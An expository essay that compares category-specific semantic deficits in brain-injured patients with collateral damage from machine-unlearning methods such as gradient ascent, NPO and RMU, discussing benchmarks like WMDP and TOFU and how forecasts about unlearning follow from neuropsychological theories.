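# What category-specific semantic impairments in patients predict about collateral damage from machine unlearning

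## Semantic memory, brain damage and machine unlearning

Some brain injuries cause a category-specific semantic impairment, in which a person loses clearly more knowledge about one kind of thing, such as animals, than about other kinds. In machine unlearning, engineers deliberately attempt something similar by changing a trained AI model so that it no longer shows some chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch.

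J.B.R. was a 23-year-old electronics student when he fell ill in 1980 with herpes simplex encephalitis (HSVE), a sudden viral infection of the brain. Some months later Warrington and Shallice (1984), in *Category Specific Semantic Impairments*, asked him to define the names of 48 inanimate objects and 48 animals and plants. He defined "briefcase" as a "small case used by students to carry papers". He answered "don't know" for "parrot" and "an insect animal" for "snail". His definitions were acceptable for 79% of the objects and 8% of the living things.

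In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), researchers tried to produce such a gap on purpose by training Zephyr-7B, a small open language model, to forget hazardous biology and hacking. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biosecurity fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing earns 25%. Its score on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. But its score on virology, an MMLU subject the researchers had hoped to preserve, dropped sharply.

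The drop in virology looks like collateral damage, meaning the loss of knowledge or ability that the unlearning was meant to leave alone. Neuropsychologists have spent four decades asking why patients like J.B.R. lose some kinds of knowledge and keep others. Their answers might also predict where collateral damage will fall in a model and which target knowledge will survive. No published study appears to make the whole comparison, so any forecast about models is an inference from the patient literature, not a claim made by the neuropsychologists themselves.

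### Semantic memory and how clinicians test it

Semantic memory is general knowledge of what things are, what they are called and what properties they have. It includes knowing that parrots are birds and can copy speech, whereas remembering a particular parrot in an aunt's kitchen is part of episodic memory, the memory of events. J.B.R. also had severe trouble remembering events, but his intelligence scores were average, his speech was fluent, and he matched 20 out of 20 pairs of photographs showing the same object from usual and unusual angles. Poor sight or speech therefore doesn't explain his trouble with the parrot.

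Picture naming is the simplest test, but it is ambiguous because a patient may recognise the thing and fail to find the word. J.B.R., for example, identified 90% of the object pictures by name or description but named only 67%. Another test asks the patient to define a spoken word, without a picture. Warrington and Shallice had three judges score each definition leniently, accepting any reasonable sign of the core concept but giving no credit for the broader kind alone ("an animal"). In word-picture matching, the patient hears a word and picks one of several pictures, so he or she barely needs to speak. Two other patients in the study could not give coherent definitions and took only this test, and they too did worse on animals and foods than on objects. J.B.R. also mimed the use of objects much better than he mimed what one does with foods.

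The weak categories were the same from test to test, but the weak items were less consistent. On a set of 40 drawings, J.B.R. tended to succeed and fail on the same pictures when he repeated the test, but his success with a picture was a poor predictor of his success with the matching word. Warrington and Shallice took this as a sign of separate visual and verbal stores of meaning. Whether or not they were right, the result is a reason not to equate a single failed test with lost knowledge.

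J.B.R.'s gap might arise simply because animals are harder. Matching the words for frequency helps rule this out, but a double dissociation is better evidence. In a double dissociation, one patient is worse on A than B and another is worse on B than A. Difficulty alone cannot produce both patterns. Some patients are worse on objects than on living things, though they are rarer.

HSVE tends to damage the temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, and often leaves survivors with worse knowledge of living things than of manmade ones. Semantic dementia progressively shrinks the front of these lobes, called the anterior temporal lobes, and erodes knowledge of all kinds. A patient may call a crow a "bird", later an "animal" and finally a "thing". Because specific knowledge tends to be lost early, researchers separate everyday, basic-level names such as "dog" or "car" from subordinate names such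 as "poodle" or "Rolls Royce". Both illnesses damage the anterior temporal lobes, yet semantic dementia rarely impairs one category much more than others.

### Why brains and models are comparable at all

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) start *Distributed Representations* with the most straightforward way to store things in a network of simple units, which is to give each thing its own unit. They call this a local representation. In such a network, one could delete the parrot unit without affecting the canary, and we could learn nothing about a model's losses from a patient's.

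The encyclopedia entry *Parallel Distributed Processing Models of Memory* describes the alternative, a distributed representation, in which each item is a pattern of activation over many units. Knowledge is stored in the strengths, or weights, of the connections between units. Each fact depends on many connections, each of which also serves many other facts. Rogers and McClelland (2008), in *Précis of Semantic Cognition*, based a theory of human semantic memory on this idea. In their theory, weights control how activation flows among simple units, and experience gradually adjusts those weights. Training a language model or image generator also adjusts weights gradually.

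A little arithmetic shows what follows. Let a single layer of connections $W$ turn a cue $x$ (a list of which units are on) into an output $Wx$. To move the output for cue $x_1$ in some direction $d$, a training step adds $\eta\, d\, x_1^{\top}$ to the weights, where $\eta$ is the step size. The output for any other cue $x_2$ then changes as well, by

$$\Delta W\, x_2 = \eta\, d\, (x_1 \cdot x_2).$$

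The last factor is the number of units that both cues switch on. Suppose "robin" switches on units 1, 2 and 3, "canary" units 1, 2 and 4, and "hammer" units 5, 6 and 7. A change that moves the output for "robin" by three steps moves the output for "canary" by two and does not change the output for "hammer". This overlap also lets such networks generalise to new patterns that resemble stored ones, which *Perspectives in Memory Research* lists among the attractions of the early models. Learning about robins can therefore help the network with canaries, but removing robins can damage what it has learned about canaries.

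Real networks have many layers, and the overlap that matters is in their internal states, which nobody can read off a list. A larger difference is that a virus kills brain tissue regardless of what it stores, while an unlearning algorithm changes the strengths of connections without removing them, and is usually designed to protect other data. The comparison rests on brains and networks both storing different knowledge in the same places, so predictions that depend on tissue being dead deserve less trust.

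### How unlearning works

Machine unlearning uses two datasets. The forget set $D_f$ contains the data whose influence the engineer wants to remove, and the retain set $D_r$ contains data on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. A language model with weights $\theta$ assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to each text $y$ that might follow a prompt $x$. Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which moves each weight a small step in the direction that makes the correct text more probable.

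**Gradient ascent** runs this backwards on the forget set. It minimises

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

which makes the forget-set texts ever less probable. The trouble is that a logarithm has no floor. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show in a simple classifier that the push stays about as strong after the model has stopped giving the unwanted answer, so the weights keep travelling. In their language-model runs general performance soon fell to zero and the output turned to gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse.

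**Negative preference optimisation** (NPO) is their repair. It compares the current model with the original one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

For each example, NPO multiplies the gradient used in gradient ascent by $2\pi_\theta^\beta / (\pi_\theta^\beta + \pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta)$. This factor starts at 1 because the two models are initially identical. With $\beta = 1$, it falls to about 0.02 once an answer has become a hundred times less probable than it was, so that example then has little effect on the weights. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues analyse a logistic-regression setting in which the distance from the original weights grows linearly with the number of steps under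 gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO.

Engineers usually add a term for the retain set, as Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, set out in their survey:

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}.$$

$L_{\text{retain}}$ is either the ordinary training loss on $D_r$ or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions there. Zhang and colleagues found that raising this term's weight from 0 to 2 improved forgetting as well as retention, though raising it to 5 undid some of the gain. The improvement in forgetting surprised them, because one would expect a term that protects other knowledge to weaken forgetting. They conjecture that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the particular facts, so the model replies fluently with the wrong names.

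**Representation misdirection** (RMU), the method behind the Zephyr result, does not act on the answers directly. For each piece of text, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, its hidden state. Write $h_\theta(x)$ for the hidden state at one chosen layer and $h_{\text{ref}}(x)$ for the same state in a frozen copy of the original model. RMU minimises

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\left\| h_\theta(x) - c\,u \right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_r}\left\| h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{ref}}(x) \right\|^2.$$

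Here $u$ is a random unit vector, and *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes $c$ as the coefficient that sets the target's length. The first term pushes the hidden states of forget-set text towards a single meaningless point, while the second keeps those of retain-set text where they were. An earlier version in *The WMDP Benchmark* aimed at something closer to ignorance. It took the hidden state for a prompt such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism", subtracted the state for the matching "expert" prompt, and pushed along the difference. The random vector later replaced this difference. In both versions the researchers changed only three layers.

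Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, explain why a random vector is a safe choice. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost certainly nearly at right angles to any given concept's direction. The engineer must draw the vector once and keep it, because a fresh draw at every step pushes the states in unrelated directions, so they end up close to where they began. Dang and colleagues then replaced the random vector with a direction associated with true statements. In Mistral-7B, another small open model, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 55.7% to 25.0%, about as far as with the random vector, and scores on a test of truthfulness rose. The MMLU score also fell, from 59.6% to 53.0%. The side effects of unlearning can thus include new behaviour as well as lost knowledge, and neuropsychologists' tests of patients were not built to detect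 new behaviour.

Concept erasure is unlearning meant to stop an image generator from drawing a chosen object, person or style. It is usually applied to diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many small steps. At each step, the network uses the text prompt to help predict which part of the current picture is noise. To erase Van Gogh's style, engineers commonly retrain the network until its prediction for a prompt with the painter's name matches its prediction for a substitute, such as "a painting" or an empty prompt. Some methods change only the weights through which the prompt influences the picture. Prompts for other concepts serve as the retain set. Testers then generate images and count how often the erased concept and its neighbours still appear.

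### How researchers score the result

Forget accuracy is the share of questions about the target that the model still answers correctly. Retained utility is its performance on everything else, such as MMLU or ordinary conversation. Neither measure is enough to tell whether the target knowledge is gone. Residual knowledge is knowledge that remains in the model after unlearning, whether or not it shows in the model's answers. One way to look for it is relearning, which refers to both further training after damage or unlearning and the recovery that results.

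A better comparison is with a retain-only model, which is trained without the forget set and so never learned that material. The TOFU benchmark makes such a model practical to train. It has 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each, so researchers can fine-tune one copy of a model on all of the authors and another on only those to be kept. After unlearning the first copy, they use a statistical test to compare how the two models treat the forgotten authors. Zhang and colleagues count forgetting as meaningful when the test's p-value is above 0.05, meaning it finds no significant difference between the models. When 10% of the authors were to be forgotten, only NPO with a retain term passed while keeping most of the model's general performance.

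When unlearning is judged against a retain-only model, lower forget accuracy is not always better. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, point out that a retain-only model may still give partly correct answers, because its training data contains the same information elsewhere or because it sometimes guesses correctly. A model that refuses every question has a forget accuracy of zero but resembles the retain-only model less. Patients have no such reference. Warrington and Shallice could compare J.B.R. with a healthy man of the same age and occupation, but not with an adult who had never learned about animals.

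### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

According to the 2024 web page for the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, unlearning methods "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether". After unlearning with the early version of RMU, simple classifiers trained to read the right answers out of the hidden states did barely better than chance. But the researchers are more cautious in the paper than on the web page, and allow that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it" because it changes only three layers.

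Ren and colleagues sort methods by what their designers intend. Gradient ascent and NPO aim at removal and RMU at suppression, though they add that many methods of the first sort may in practice only suppress. Yoon and colleagues go further and argue that the field overuses the word. They would keep "machine unlearning" for a procedure whose result is close to a retain-only model, in symbols

$$\text{Dist}\left(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\, \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\right) \le \tau,$$

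where $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model, $\Theta_R$ is a model retrained on the retain set alone, $\mathcal{L}$ is the spread of models that repeated training runs would give, and $\tau$ is a tolerance. By this standard they class gradient ascent and NPO as suppression of outputs and RMU as obfuscation of internal states.

One objection is that retraining a large model for every deletion request is too expensive. Yoon and colleagues reply that the goal stays the same even if it is hard to reach, and that researchers can specify a cheaper substitute for the reference or claim less. Another objection is that suppressing a model's output is often enough, since a user who cannot extract a recipe cannot use it. Yoon and colleagues agree, but want such work called something else. They would also accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if it came with qualifiers tied to explicit guarantees. That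 outcome seems more likely, given how many papers already use the word broadly.

Their argument also changes what counts as damage. If someone trains a model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission, and the model gets better at mathematics in general, unlearning in the strict sense would have to remove that improvement, even if every user would rather keep it. Similarly, Zephyr might have been worse at virology if it had never read the hazardous papers, and that part of the drop would be a correct result of deletion. *The WMDP Benchmark* has no retain-only model with which to measure that part.

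## Which kinds of knowledge patients lose together

J.B.R. was one of four HSVE survivors whom Warrington and Shallice tested, and the other three had the same weakness to differing degrees. S.B.Y., a 48-year-old naval engineer, recognised 75% of the pictures of objects and gave acceptable definitions for 52% of their names, but scored zero on both tasks for living things. He defined a wasp as a "bird that flies" and holly as "what you drink". K.B. and I.N.G. took only the word-picture matching test, which had five pictures to choose from, so chance was 20%. K.B. got 45% of the animals and 85% of the objects right, while I.N.G. got 80% and 97%.

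All the patients who were tested on food names also did badly on them. The foods included cake, bread, beer and chips, so a loss of knowledge about living things alone would not easily explain this. J.B.R. identified 20% of the food pictures and 87% of the object pictures. In the miming test, he got 20% of the foods and 65% of the objects right. He knew that 93% of the food words named a food, but could explain which food for only 30%.

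So far the examiners had chosen categories based on what they had noticed in the clinic. To get a wider and less biased sample, they took 26 categories from published word norms and asked J.B.R. to define 12 fairly common words from each. They also calculated how many he should have got right based only on how rare the words were. For instance, if he had defined 58% of the words in a given rarity band on an earlier test, each word from that band added 0.58 to the expected score. The table gives some of his results, with those of the healthy man of the same age and occupation.

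| Category (12 words each) | J.B.R. | Expected from word frequency | Healthy man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 10 | 8.6 | 12 |
| Body parts | 10 | 10.3 | 11 |
| Tools | 8 | 8.5 | 11 |
| Animals | 6 | 9.5 | 11 |
| Metals | 4 | 9.6 | 6 |
| Musical instruments | 2 | 8.1 | 12 |
| Types of cloth | 2 | 8.5 | 8 |
| Precious stones | 1 | 6.1 | 8 |
| Diseases | 1 | 6.7 | 9 |
| Fruit | 0 | 7.7 | 9 |
| Vegetables | 0 | 6.9 | 11 |

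J.B.R.'s deficits did not follow the division between living and manmade things. He could define only two musical instruments, yet he did as well on body parts as on furniture. His score for animals, the category he is best known for, was in the middle, and the shortfall was not statistically significant. The words were common, which may have helped him. His metals score is weaker evidence of a deficit than it seems, because the healthy man tested for comparison also found metals hard to define.

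Warrington and Shallice suggested that people tell members of most of the lost categories apart by look, taste or feel, and members of the preserved ones by use. They admitted that musical instruments and body parts fitted this account badly. Gainotti (2015), in *Inborn and experience-dependent models of categorical brain organization*, lists later papers that found the same exceptions: six in which musical instruments were lost or spared along with living things, and ten in which body parts were lost or spared along with manmade objects.

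*When living things and other 'sensory quality' categories behave in the same fashion* (2001) tested five patients with probable HSVE on living things and on three other categories chosen in advance on theoretical grounds, namely edible substances, materials and liquids. In all five patients, scores on these three categories closely mirrored scores on living things. One patient, M.U., had a marked deficit for living things and also did badly on the other three categories, while the other four patients had no marked loss on either.

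### The opposite loss, on the same pictures

Warrington and Shallice could already cite a patient, V.E.R., who understood the names of foods, animals and plants better than the names of objects. Hillis and Caramazza (1991), in *Category-Specific Naming and Comprehension Impairment*, made a tighter comparison by giving two patients with opposite problems the same 144 pictures. The pictures, 46 of which showed animals, came from ten categories matched for average word length.

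J.J., aged 67, had had a stroke, and P.S., aged 45, had suffered a severe blow to the head. In both patients, most of the brain damage was in the left temporal lobe. Six months later, their scores were as follows.

| | Naming aloud | Naming in writing | Matching a spoken word to a picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| J.J., animals | 91% | 70% | 91% |
| J.J., everything else | 20% | 15% | 60% |
| P.S., animals | 39% | 35% | 94% |
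| P.S., vegetables | 25% | 33% | 92% |
| P.S., everything else | 90% | 77% | 100% |

In the matching test, a patient got credit for a word only if he accepted the right picture and rejected both a related and an unrelated one. P.S. did nearly as well on animals as on other things, but Hillis and Caramazza point out that one can pass this test with incomplete knowledge, so his score doesn't establish that he had lost only the names. When they later asked him to define words, about 16% of his definitions of animals and vegetables were wrong (he called a heron "a fish"), while he defined everything else correctly. J.J. described a heron accurately, including its long legs and habit of standing in water, but of a melon he could say only that it was a soft fruit, explaining that he had "forgotten too many things".

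The gaps were stable. In seven sessions over two weeks, J.J. always named at least 72% of the animals and at most 17% of the other items. The patients' interests did not explain the gaps either. J.J.'s hobbies were carpentry and mechanics, while P.S. hunted, visited wildlife reserves and watched documentaries about animals.

Even in this unusually clean pair of cases, vehicles partly followed the pattern for animals. J.J. named vehicles better than most other non-animals, while P.S. named them worse than the other things he was good at. Seven months later J.J. named every animal and 58% to 70% of the items in each other category except vehicles, which he still named better. Hillis and Caramazza speculate that animals and vehicles share a feature, perhaps the ability to move, which J.J. had kept and P.S. had partly lost. However, the ability to move would not explain why fruit followed the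 same pattern as vehicles at the first test.

### Familiarity and other confounds

Besides one being alive and the other not, animals and household objects differ in familiarity, word frequency and visual complexity. Most people see a kettle more often than a rhinoceros, the word "kettle" is more common, and a drawing of a kettle is simpler. These differences are the usual confounds, meaning they might by themselves produce the gap in patients' performance between the two categories.

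The standard remedy is a matched list. Researchers ask healthy people to rate a large set of drawings, then choose animals and objects with the same average ratings. They can also use a statistical model to estimate how much each rating affects a patient's success, then check whether category still matters after allowing for that. Researchers used this second method with S.B.Y., testing him on 100 drawings with published familiarity ratings. He identified 13% of the animals, 25% of the foods and 60% of the objects, and the differences between objects and the other two categories remained significant after the adjustment. Foods are also a useful check because healthy people in a separate experiment rated them the most familiar of the items for a given word frequency, yet patients still failed on them.

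Many animals are unfamiliar, so the manmade objects matched to them tend to be unusual, and the list no longer represents what people ordinarily know about manmade things. Researchers can also always find another variable to match. Keith Laws, in *Illusions of Normality* (2005), mentions a study that matched its items on 17 variables.

Musical instruments are the most disputed case. Some neuropsychologists attribute their link with living things to poorly matched test items, since instruments tend to be unfamiliar and people learn their names late. Gainotti replies with two studies that still found the link after controlling for such factors. One used lists controlled for frequency, familiarity and complexity. In the other, a patient with a severe visual disorder made about as many errors on instruments as on animals, fruit and vegetables, even after statistical adjustment for familiarity,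 frequency of use and how typical each item was. Gainotti accepts that some of the reported links may still be artefacts of poor control, and that others may depend on the exact location of the damage. That seems a fair reading, given that J.B.R. scored 2, compared with 8 predicted from word frequency and 12 for a healthy man.

Laws reviewed 33 case studies and found that 22 only compared the patient's own scores on living and nonliving things. Only seven used data from healthy people in the statistical analysis. When the pictures are matched, healthy people often name living things better and faster than nonliving things, although researchers had assumed that living things were harder. A patient who scores equally on both may therefore have lost more knowledge of living things.

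A small calculation shows how. Let $z_L$ and $z_N$ be a patient's scores on living and nonliving things, measured in standard deviations from the healthy average, and let $r$ be the correlation between the two scores among healthy people. The standardised gap is

$$Z_D = \frac{z_L - z_N}{\sqrt{2 - 2r}}.$$

Suppose healthy people name 90% of the living things with a standard deviation of 5 points, and 80% of the nonliving things with a standard deviation of 10, and that $r$ is 0.5. A patient who names 70% of each has no raw gap, but $z_L$ is −4 and $z_N$ is −1, so $Z_D$ is −3, well past the usual significance threshold of 1.96. With a small control group, even this formula overstates the certainty because it treats the group's mean and standard deviation as exact.

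Easy pictures also distort the comparison. If healthy people name almost every picture correctly, the standard deviation of their scores is tiny, so a patient's few extra errors look enormous. According to Laws, such ceiling effects in studies of people with Alzheimer's disease exaggerated the number of deficits for living things and hid deficits for nonliving things. Laws and Sartori (2005) add that the same patient can appear impaired for living things on one task and for nonliving things on another.

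Laws doubts that anyone had convincingly shown a double dissociation, though he does not deny that category deficits exist. His doubt seems too strong for J.J. and P.S., the patients Hillis and Caramazza described. The study did not compare them with healthy people or match the pictures for familiarity. But both men named the same pictures, and J.J. was 71 points better on animals while P.S. was about 50 points worse. Any healthy baseline that made J.J.'s gap look ordinary would make P.S.'s look even more extreme. Laws's criticism is stronger against the many published cases with a modest gap and no opposite patient.

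### What the published cases add up to

In *What are the facts of semantic category-specific deficits?*, Capitani, Laiacona and colleagues (2003) reviewed the published cases one by one. They found 79 with enough information for their purposes. Patients were disproportionately worse on biological categories in 61 of these cases and on artefacts (manmade things) in 18. They judged that fewer than half of the reported cases gave data that could be interpreted both statistically and theoretically.

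They concluded from the better evidence that patients can lose knowledge of animals without losing knowledge of fruit and vegetables, or the reverse. Brain damage therefore separates knowledge of animals, of fruit and vegetables, and of artefacts. J.J., for example, kept his knowledge of animals but lost his knowledge of vegetables. *Category-specific naming deficit following cerebral infarction*, by Hart, Berndt and Caramazza, describes a patient who had selective trouble naming fruit and vegetables after a stroke. A simple division between living and nonliving things does not predict either case.

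Capitani and colleagues also found that losing a category does not go with losing one type of property. The reviewed cases did not fit the idea that people recognise animals mainly by sight, which would suggest that a patient who has lost knowledge of animals will chiefly forget what they look like and remember what they eat or where they live. Gainotti disagrees in part, citing several closely studied patients whose visual knowledge of living things was worse than their other knowledge, though he acknowledges that Capitani and colleagues had criticised the methods of some of those studies. He also notes that researchers have trouble saying what a "functional" property of a wild animal would be. A tiger has no use in the sense that a hammer does, so comparing visual and functional knowledge may not test the same thing for animals and tools.

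The ratio of 61 to 18 doesn't measure how often each kind of loss occurs, because researchers write up single patients who are striking. Warrington and Shallice chose theirs after noticing the gap in the clinic. HSVE survivors with an even loss across categories attract less attention. Lowe, Knapp and Lambon Ralph observe that neuropsychologists have studied HSVE patients largely because some have category-specific impairments.

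Selection can also make losses look sharper than they are. If the gaps between a thousand patients' knowledge of living and nonliving things formed a bell curve centred near zero, and journals published only the fifty largest gaps in each direction, readers would see two distinct types of patient and nobody in between. The finding that only one of five patients with probable HSVE had a marked deficit for living things fits this picture, though five is a very small sample. Studies of whole groups, such as the comparison of HSVE with semantic dementia discussed later, are a better guide to what is typical. Single cases are still good evidence that a given combination of lost and preserved knowledge is possible.

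### A category gap that changed direction

M.S. had herpes simplex virus encephalitis (HSVE) in 1970. The infection destroyed most of the underside of both temporal lobes and left him with object agnosia, a severe difficulty in recognising objects by sight. For more than 40 years he has also done worse with living than nonliving things on fluency tests, which ask a person to list as many members of a category as possible.

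Seijdel, Scholte and de Haan (2021), in *Visual features drive the category-specific impairments on categorization tasks*, gave the patient two simple sorting tasks. In one, he saw 160 photographs of outdoor scenes, such as beaches, forests, streets and car parks, and pressed a button to say whether each was natural or manmade. In the other, he sorted 80 pictures of single objects or animals into animate (dogs, cats, butterflies and flies) and inanimate (cars, buses, cabinets and chairs). He did better on inanimate objects than on animals, as his history would suggest, but better on natural scenes than on manmade ones. Most of his errors on animals were on insects.

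M.S. was weak on manmade scenes and natural objects, whereas the loss of a single store of knowledge about natural things would have predicted worse performance on natural pictures in both tasks. The researchers suspected that the pictures' visual features were responsible, and turned to convolutional networks, image classifiers that pass a picture through layers of small filters. They used a ResNet, in which extra connections carry signals around each block of layers, so the network still gives an answer when a block is deleted. A ten-layer version sorted both sets of pictures almost perfectly. After the researchers removed its last block, its accuracy fell for manmade scenes and natural objects, as M.S.'s had, and rose slightly for natural scenes. Removing an earlier block generally made the network put every picture into the same category.

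The network had been trained to label pictures and had no other information about animals or furniture, so the researchers infer that visual features alone can produce an apparent category deficit. The damaged network also made more errors on the scenes that M.S. had got wrong. On objects, its errors did not overlap significantly with his. M.S. had trouble mainly with insects, while the network did poorly on both insects and mammals.

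Seijdel and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one type of network and one type of damage. They also did not match the pictures for complexity or viewpoint, so they cannot say which features mattered, though they suggest spiky shapes or straight lines. Their explanation fits M.S.'s sorting results better than the rest of his history, because he is also bad at listing animals from memory, which involves no picture. It also does not easily explain why J.B.R. failed to define spoken words. The experiment still gives reason for caution about any category gap measured with a single kind of test, because a different set of pictures reversed the gap here.

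### How far a loss spreads

Most of the losses are a matter of degree. S.B.Y. could define only about half of the object names, even though objects were his better category. I.N.G. was only 17 points worse on animals than on objects. Knowledge of a single item could also be partly lost. J.B.R., for example, knew that a daffodil was a plant but nothing more about it. A pass-or-fail score hides this partial knowledge, and because the examiners gave no credit for knowing only the broad kind, the loss looks more complete than it was.

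Some losses do have sharp boundaries. Adjusted for word frequency, J.B.R.'s scores on the 26 categories fell into two clusters, one near the expected level and one far below it. A statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.005). P.S. correctly defined every word outside the animal and vegetable categories. But neither patient's boundary matches a single everyday category. J.B.R.'s low-scoring cluster contained fruit, gemstones, diseases and trumpets.

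Other patients lose equally odd combinations of categories. In *Questioning the living/nonliving dichotomy*, Siri, Kensinger and colleagues describe J.P., who had HSVE at 22 and then surgery to remove part of his left temporal lobe. He was severely impaired at naming and identifying fruit, vegetables and musical instruments. His knowledge of animals and birds sometimes seemed better. The researchers take his case to support the idea that the brain organises knowledge by properties that cut across categories.

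*A selective deficit in imageable concepts* (Gvion and Friedmann, 2013) describes a still broader loss in a stroke patient named Nissim. He could discuss the social risks of unemployment but could not come up with "ball", "spoon", "carrot" or "giraffe". Given spoken definitions, he found the right word for 80% of abstract targets and 48% of equally common ones that can be pictured. He could name the son of the biblical Abraham, of whom he had no visual image, but not his own son. Tests with pictures and sentences showed that his understanding was impaired as well as his naming. S.B.Y. had a similar gap, defining 94% of uncommon abstract words and 50% of equally uncommon concrete ones. Both men's losses are easier to describe as a loss of things one can picture than as a list of damaged categories, which would cover most of the physical world.

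These cases suggest where to look for collateral damage in a model. An engineer who erases one topic would normally check the topics next to it in a syllabus or catalogue, as the WMDP researchers did with virology. If models resemble these patients, some of the damage will fall on topics that share properties with the target but are classified elsewhere. Warrington and Shallice found J.B.R.'s trouble with gemstones and musical instruments only because they had taken their categories from a general list. Engineers could similarly sample test questions from the full range of subjects the model covers, including those that seem unrelated to the forget set.

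## Why damage follows categories, and what each explanation forecasts

Few engineers can test everything a model knows, so it would help to know where to look first for collateral damage. That depends on why the patients lost the particular knowledge they did. One explanation is that the brain stores knowledge by type of property, such as how things look or what they are for. Another is that evolution has given people separate circuits for animals and plants. A third is that things with many properties in common are stored together, whatever their category. Each explanation leads to a different forecast about unlearning, though these forecasts are inferences that the neuropsychologists did not make themselves.

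### Storage by type of property

Warrington and Shallice suggested that people tell things apart by their sensory qualities or by their use, an idea that became known as the sensory/functional theory. It supposes that one part of the brain stores what things look like and another stores what they are for. Damage to the first part would hurt knowledge of both animals and gemstones, even though no part of the brain is devoted to either.

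In *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, Farah and McClelland (1991) first checked the premise that living things are known mainly by their appearance and nonliving things by their use. They gave 42 students dictionary definitions of the living and nonliving things that Warrington and Shallice had used. Half the students underlined everything about an item's appearance, and the other half everything about what it does or is for. Definitions of living things averaged 2.68 visual descriptions and 0.35 functional ones (7.7 to 1), while those of nonliving things averaged 1.57 and 1.11 (1.4 to 1). The definitions of living things therefore mostly describe appearance, but even those of nonliving things describe appearance more often than use.

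Farah and McClelland then built a small network with 24 units for names, 24 for pictures and 80 for meanings. Of the meaning units, 60 stood for visual properties and 20 for functional ones, roughly the overall ratio in the definitions. The name and picture units were not directly connected to each other, so the network could get from a picture to a name only through the meaning units. They made up ten living and ten nonliving things as random patterns over these units. On average, a living thing used 16.1 visual and 2.1 functional units, and a nonliving thing used 9.4 visual and 6.7 functional units. The training rule worked as in the earlier robin and canary example.

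After training, the network matched every name and picture correctly. The researchers then destroyed a random share of either the visual or the functional meaning units. They counted an answer as correct if it was closer to the right pattern than to any of the other 19, so guessing would be correct 5% of the time.

| Units destroyed | Visual damage: living | Visual damage: nonliving | Functional damage: living | Functional damage: nonliving |
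|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 86% | 91% | 100% | 93% |
| 60% | 70% | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| 80% | 22% | 80% | 100% | 87% |
| 99% | 5% | 73% | 100% | 73% |

With almost all the visual units removed, the network performed at chance on living things but still got 73% of the nonliving ones right. Damage to the functional units affected only nonliving things. The network thus produced a double dissociation even though no unit was reserved for either category. Four variants of the model gave the same pattern, including one with equal numbers of visual and functional units.

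One objection to the visual explanation is that patients who have lost knowledge of animals have usually lost more than knowledge of how animals look. J.B.R. could not say that parrots talk. A man tested by Silveri and Gainotti could identify only 58% of animals from non-visual clues such as "king of the jungle", which healthy people found easy. If the disease had damaged only a visual store, he should have done well.

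Farah and McClelland reply that each unit in a pattern needs input from the others to reach its proper level of activity, so when most of a pattern is lost, the rest may fail too. They tested this by destroying 99% of the visual units and measuring only the functional units, which they left intact. On a scale where the undamaged network scores 1, the match with the correct functional pattern was 0.81 for nonliving things and 0.65 for living things. The match was worse for living things because they have too few functional units to sustain the correct activity on their own.

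This only partly answers the objection. In the model, functional knowledge of living things still suffers less than visual knowledge, and the same should be true of patients. Some patients do fit this pattern. One, described by Basso and colleagues, was at chance on questions about appearance but got 35 of 42 functional questions right, most of them about living things. But in their review, Capitani and colleagues found no general link between losing a category and losing one type of property.

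The premise is also in dispute. Caramazza and Shelton (1998), in *Domain-Specific Knowledge Systems in the Brain*, rejected the sensory/functional theory and found no significant difference between living things and artefacts in their own version of the underlining task. Gainotti (2012), in *The Role of Body-Related and Environmental Sources of Knowledge in the Construction*, attributes the disagreement to the instructions. Farah and McClelland counted a property as functional only if it described what a thing does or is for, while Caramazza and Shelton compared sensory properties with all others, which would include where an animal lives.

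Gainotti would replace the two broad types with finer ones. Healthy people rate vision as their main source of knowledge about both living things and artefacts. They rate the other senses second for living things, and touch and movement second for artefacts. This would explain why body parts tend to be impaired or spared along with tools, since people know both by moving and touching them. The finer types also fit the usual sites of damage. Patients with a deficit for living things tend to have damage at the front of both temporal lobes, where visual information is combined with sound, smell and taste. Patients with a deficit for artefacts tend to have damage in left frontal and parietal areas involved in touch and action.

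If a model's weights also separate types of property, unlearning one type of fact about a subject should damage the same type of fact about many other subjects. For example, removing knowledge of how to recognise poisonous mushrooms might make the model worse at describing what moths and gemstones look like, while leaving it able to say which mushrooms people farm. An engineer could check for this by sorting the test questions by type of property (appearance, use, place, date) as well as by subject. There is more reason to expect this pattern in a model trained on both pictures and text than in one trained only on text, which learns both what a moth looks like and what a hammer is for from text.

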